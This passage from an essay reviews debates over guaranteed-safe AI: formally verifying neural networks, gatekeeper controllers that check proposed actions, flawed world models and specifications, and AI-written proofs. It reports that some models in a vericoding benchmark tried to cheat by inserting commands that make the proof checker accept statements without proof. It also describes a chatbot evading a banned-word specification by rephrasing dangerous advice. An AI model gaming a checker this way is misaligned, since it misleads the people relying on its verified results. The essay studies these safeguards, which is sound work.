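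Developers could train a model to be easier to verify, but this approach, called certified training, has so far made image classifiers much less accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect guarantees to become easier to produce over time, because developers can reuse specifications and verification tools for each new system. Even with that reuse, every new network would still lose accuracy from certified training.

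Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by replacing networks with code. Hatfield-Dodds replies that hand-written or AI-written programs won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so some unverified networks will remain in use. ACAS Xu is an example of the pressure to use networks, since researchers replaced its readable lookup table with neural networks to save memory.

### Checking actions instead of weights

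A gatekeeper can make a system safer without any analysis of the AI inside it. In the earlier example, a car is heading for a wall and can brake at 5 meters per second every second. An AI of any size drives the car by proposing an acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and the gatekeeper allows each proposal only if the car could still stop before the wall afterwards.

Suppose the car is 45 meters from the wall and moving at 20 meters per second, and the AI outputs a command to accelerate by 3 meters per second every second.

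1. After 0.1 seconds the car would be going 20.3 meters per second, with 43.0 meters left. Stopping would take 41.2 meters, so the gatekeeper allows the action.
2. The AI makes the same request again. The car would then be going 20.6 meters per second, with 40.9 meters left, and stopping would take 42.4. The gatekeeper rejects the request and brakes.

Braking at that moment stops the car 1.8 meters from the wall. The check takes a few multiplications, no matter how many parameters the AI has.

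Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a general version called the black-box simplex architecture. An unverified advanced controller runs the system, and the verifier only has to show that a simpler backup controller could still recover the system over the next few steps. A short-term guarantee is enough because the gatekeeper keeps renewing it.

ARCH-COMP results give a rough idea of whether such checks could run fast enough when the backup controller is itself a neural network. JuliaReach needed 9.5 seconds to follow the simulated drone for 50 steps from a narrow starting set. At that rate, two steps would take about 0.4 seconds, which is too slow for the drone's 0.1-second control step, but only by a factor of about four. immrax covered all five seconds of the two-car problem in 0.12 seconds. Online checks for small systems therefore look feasible, at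 least with a server like the competition's.

A gatekeeper needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can brake, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off its controller while it is moving would be dangerous. A chatbot can decline to answer, though it can't take back a message that someone has already read. An AI that manages a power grid can't just stop, so its backup must be able to run the grid.

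It also needs information about the state of the system. If the distance to the wall comes from a camera and an image-recognition network, the guarantee again depends on a large network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole vehicle, which avoids defining correct object detection, but the proof must still assume a limit on the error in the measured distance. VNN-COMP's image proofs can't provide that limit for real roads, because they cover only small changes to particular pictures, or images produced by a particular generator.

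Redundant sensors help if they fail independently. Two sensors that each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times would then both miss it once in a million. Fog that obscures both sensors' view at once breaks this assumption, much as a bug in a shared software library caused two verifiers to give wrong results on the same networks.

Finally, a sound gatekeeper blocks every action it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. Panigrahy and Sharan show in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that, under strict definitions, no AI system can be free of false claims, be trusted to be so, and always match human ability, even if it is allowed to decline to answer. A gatekeeper can keep the first two properties by withholding approval when it has no proof, but users then lose whatever the blocked actions would have achieved, and neither competition measures that loss.

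### When the world model is wrong

The most detailed critique of the proposals, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), concerns the link between proofs and reality. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for certain kinds of internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

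The car example has the same weakness. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 meters per second every second, stopping from 20 meters per second takes 50 meters instead of 40. A gatekeeper that relies on the dry-road figure would let the car reach a point 45 meters from the wall at that speed. Although the proof would contain no error, the car would hit the wall at 6.3 meters per second even with full braking from there.

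Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. It can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature. For the car, it can use a lower limit on braking, with the brakes slowing the car by at least 3 meters per second every second. The guarantee then holds on the wet road too, but the car has to start braking 67 meters from the wall.

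Using a cautious world model is good in principle, and the closed-loop tools already work this way by computing sets that contain every possible state. But a more cautious model, though more likely to be true, gives the verifier larger sets to work with, so the proof may fail even for a safe system. JuliaReach, for example, could verify the drone only from a much smaller starting set than the specification allowed.

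People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a set of possible behaviors for each person and proving safety for all of them, without estimating how likely each one is. The VerticalCAS benchmark is a very small version of this problem, with a pilot who has three options at each step, and the tools checked only two fixed rules for choosing among them. A better method might cover every sequence of choices, but this pilot would still be a very simple model of a human.

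A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology to model a conversation. The obvious candidate, "the person may do anything", is sound, but it makes almost every claim about the consequences of a conversation unprovable.

Critics disagree about how much to conclude from this, and another comment on that reply denies that useful sound over-approximations are feasible at all. Results from ARCH-COMP contradict the broadest version of that claim, since its tools compute useful sound over-approximations for several nonlinear systems. However, these are sound for the given equations, and applying them to a real drone still requires measurements. Ammann's own example of a successful simplification is a robot that learned table tennis in simulation, and its modeling error has no certified limit.

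Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI powerful enough to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty, because a plan can succeed with a model that is right most of the time, while a guarantee needs a model whose errors have a known limit. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in weights that nobody can audit.

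They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then monitor those assumptions and switch to a backup when observations don't match the model. On the wet road, a monitor could detect during an early, gentle stop that the brakes were weak. Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the threats directly, because someone still has to be convinced that the model matches reality.

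### How long a guarantee can last

The strength of the guarantee is also disputed. Dickson writes that the proponents mostly promise failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that guaranteed safe AI allows specifications that permit a small probability of harm. Dickson is right about Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about making harmful actions provably impossible, but Martinez Suñe is right about Dalrymple and colleagues, who explicitly include limits on the probability of harm.

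Allowing for probability doesn't remove the dependence on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a proof that covers n steps. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the real system stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 1,000, a 50-step proof guarantees at least a 95% chance of staying safe, and a 500-step proof guarantees about 61%. A system that acts ten times a second takes about 315 million steps in a year. To guarantee a 99% chance of staying safe for the year, ε would have to be about one in 30 billion, and no proof can show that a model is that reliable. The formula gives a worst case, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. Even so, proofs for longer horizons, a major goal of closed-loop research, may add little unless confidence in the model also improves.

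*On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier survey of such doubts, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a change in accepted physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are reliable under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Unknown physics seems a minor concern compared with everyday difficulties such as wet roads and unpredictable people.

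### When the specification is wrong

The clearest disagreement about specifications is about DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. The leading cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

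A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposal is much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". A machine could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove that its software never approves an order that matches. Proving this is an ordinary software verification problem and doesn't require a model of the body.

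The narrow version's guarantee covers only listed sequences, though, so a harmful sequence that nobody has listed would pass. The same paper also proposes a system that keeps the risk of harmful uses below a set limit, using a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's criticism applies to that system.

Chess shows how much the difficulty can depend on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing well, so a world model can be simpler than the AI it helps to check. A gatekeeper that allows only legal moves is a short program, but one that allows only moves that don't lose has to look ahead. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking just three moves ahead for both players means considering about 730 million sequences. "Do no harm" resembles the second specification because it concerns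 the consequences of an action rather than its form.

Developers can specify something easier to define than harm, such as a list of words that a chatbot must not use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may correlate well with harm in normal use but stop doing so once an AI optimizes against it. A capable chatbot could give the same dangerous advice in other words and still satisfy the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a rule against advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to determine what a network believes.

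### Proofs written by AI

The proponents' prediction that AI would learn to write formal proofs has held up well. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write programs and prove them correct. The model receives only a formal specification. In one task, it has to write a function that adds two numbers given as lists of zeros and ones and returns the sum in the same form. If the proof checker rejects the result, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

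| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

In Dafny, an automatic solver does much of the proving, while in Lean the author has to build the proof in detail. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly in Lean because their Lean training had focused on mathematics rather than programs. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the program is given and only the proof is missing, the best score for a single model rose from 68% to 89% in a little over a year.

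These scores come from general-purpose 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with no extra training for the task. Specialized systems were already doing well in mathematics that year. Bursuc and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, which solved more than half of PutnamBench, a collection of formalized university competition problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

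Dickson had predicted that AI would give major support to these safety proposals only once it was superintelligent, if at all. These results make that look too pessimistic about proving. But Dickson already expected AI to help with proofs, and based the prediction mainly on modeling and specification. The mathematical results hardly test those, because competition problems come with precise statements, unlike a request to keep a power grid safe.

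The vericoding results show how this can go wrong even for small programs. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but established something other than the intended property. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

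Some models tried to cheat by inserting commands that tell the checker to accept a statement without proof, so the researchers screened for these commands and stopped models from editing the specification. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions were more often wrong.

### What cheaper proof search can and can't fix

In vericoding, the AI can change the program until it finds one with a manageable proof, but a VNN-COMP verifier has to work with the network it is given. If a true property of that network has no short proof, a better prover can't find one, and extra speed helps little when each further split doubles the number of cases.

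Ingenuity can help even when faster computation doesn't, because a property that seems to need a long proof may have a short one, such as a Lyapunov function in place of a step-by-step analysis. AI could get much better at finding such certificates, since a verifier can check every attempt. AI could also redesign the controller to make the certificate simpler.

Some properties we want a network to have are false of it, and a prover can at best find a counterexample. For instance, replacing a word with a synonym sometimes changes GPT-2's prediction, so even a far more advanced AI could not prove that it never does.

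A wrong world model or specification is harder to fix than a bad proof because it has no equivalent of a proof checker. Lean, for example, can reject a bad proof in seconds, which gives an AI feedback to learn from. But it takes a test on a wet road to discover that a model overstates how well a car brakes, and people have to notice when a specification omits something they care about. AI can suggest missing cases and draft better models, and Ammann's programme funds tools for this. Ammann expects that as proof search grows, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

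Someone also has to establish that the proof applies to the system in use. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesizer could know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, or how the user of an online chatbot could know which model is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using tamper-detecting hardware and cryptographic signatures, but Ammann's 2026 plan still lists the question as an open problem. Even the choice of processor can affect whether a proof applies, because Szász and colleagues designed networks that behave differently under different arithmetic.

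### Uses that the record supports

The results most strongly support formal guarantees for small networks with a few physically meaningful inputs. ACAS Xu is the best example because engineers can describe an encounter with five numbers, and several tools now check each competition property within two minutes. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning in aircraft. Verification suits aviation because the components have defined jobs and engineers are already required to write down operating conditions.

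A proof would be one part of the evidence for such a component. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They say engineers should maintain it from early design until the system is retired. A proof of property 3 could support the claim that ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" in certain head-on encounters. The safety case would also need evidence about the sensors, the pilot's response and the computer that runs the network.

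The closed-loop results support using verification tools to check small controllers near known operating conditions, such as a docking controller starting from a narrow range of speeds or a backup controller with a few state variables. Engineers could use the tools to find faults as well as to prove safety, since the tools disproved the airplane specification in seconds.

Verified software has the best record outside the laboratory, although neural network verification contributed little to it. In HACMS, a programme of the US defense research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter. The obstacle was the labor of verification, which grew quickly with the size of the software. AI-written proofs address that obstacle. Software such as a firewall also has a much clearer specification than a chatbot.
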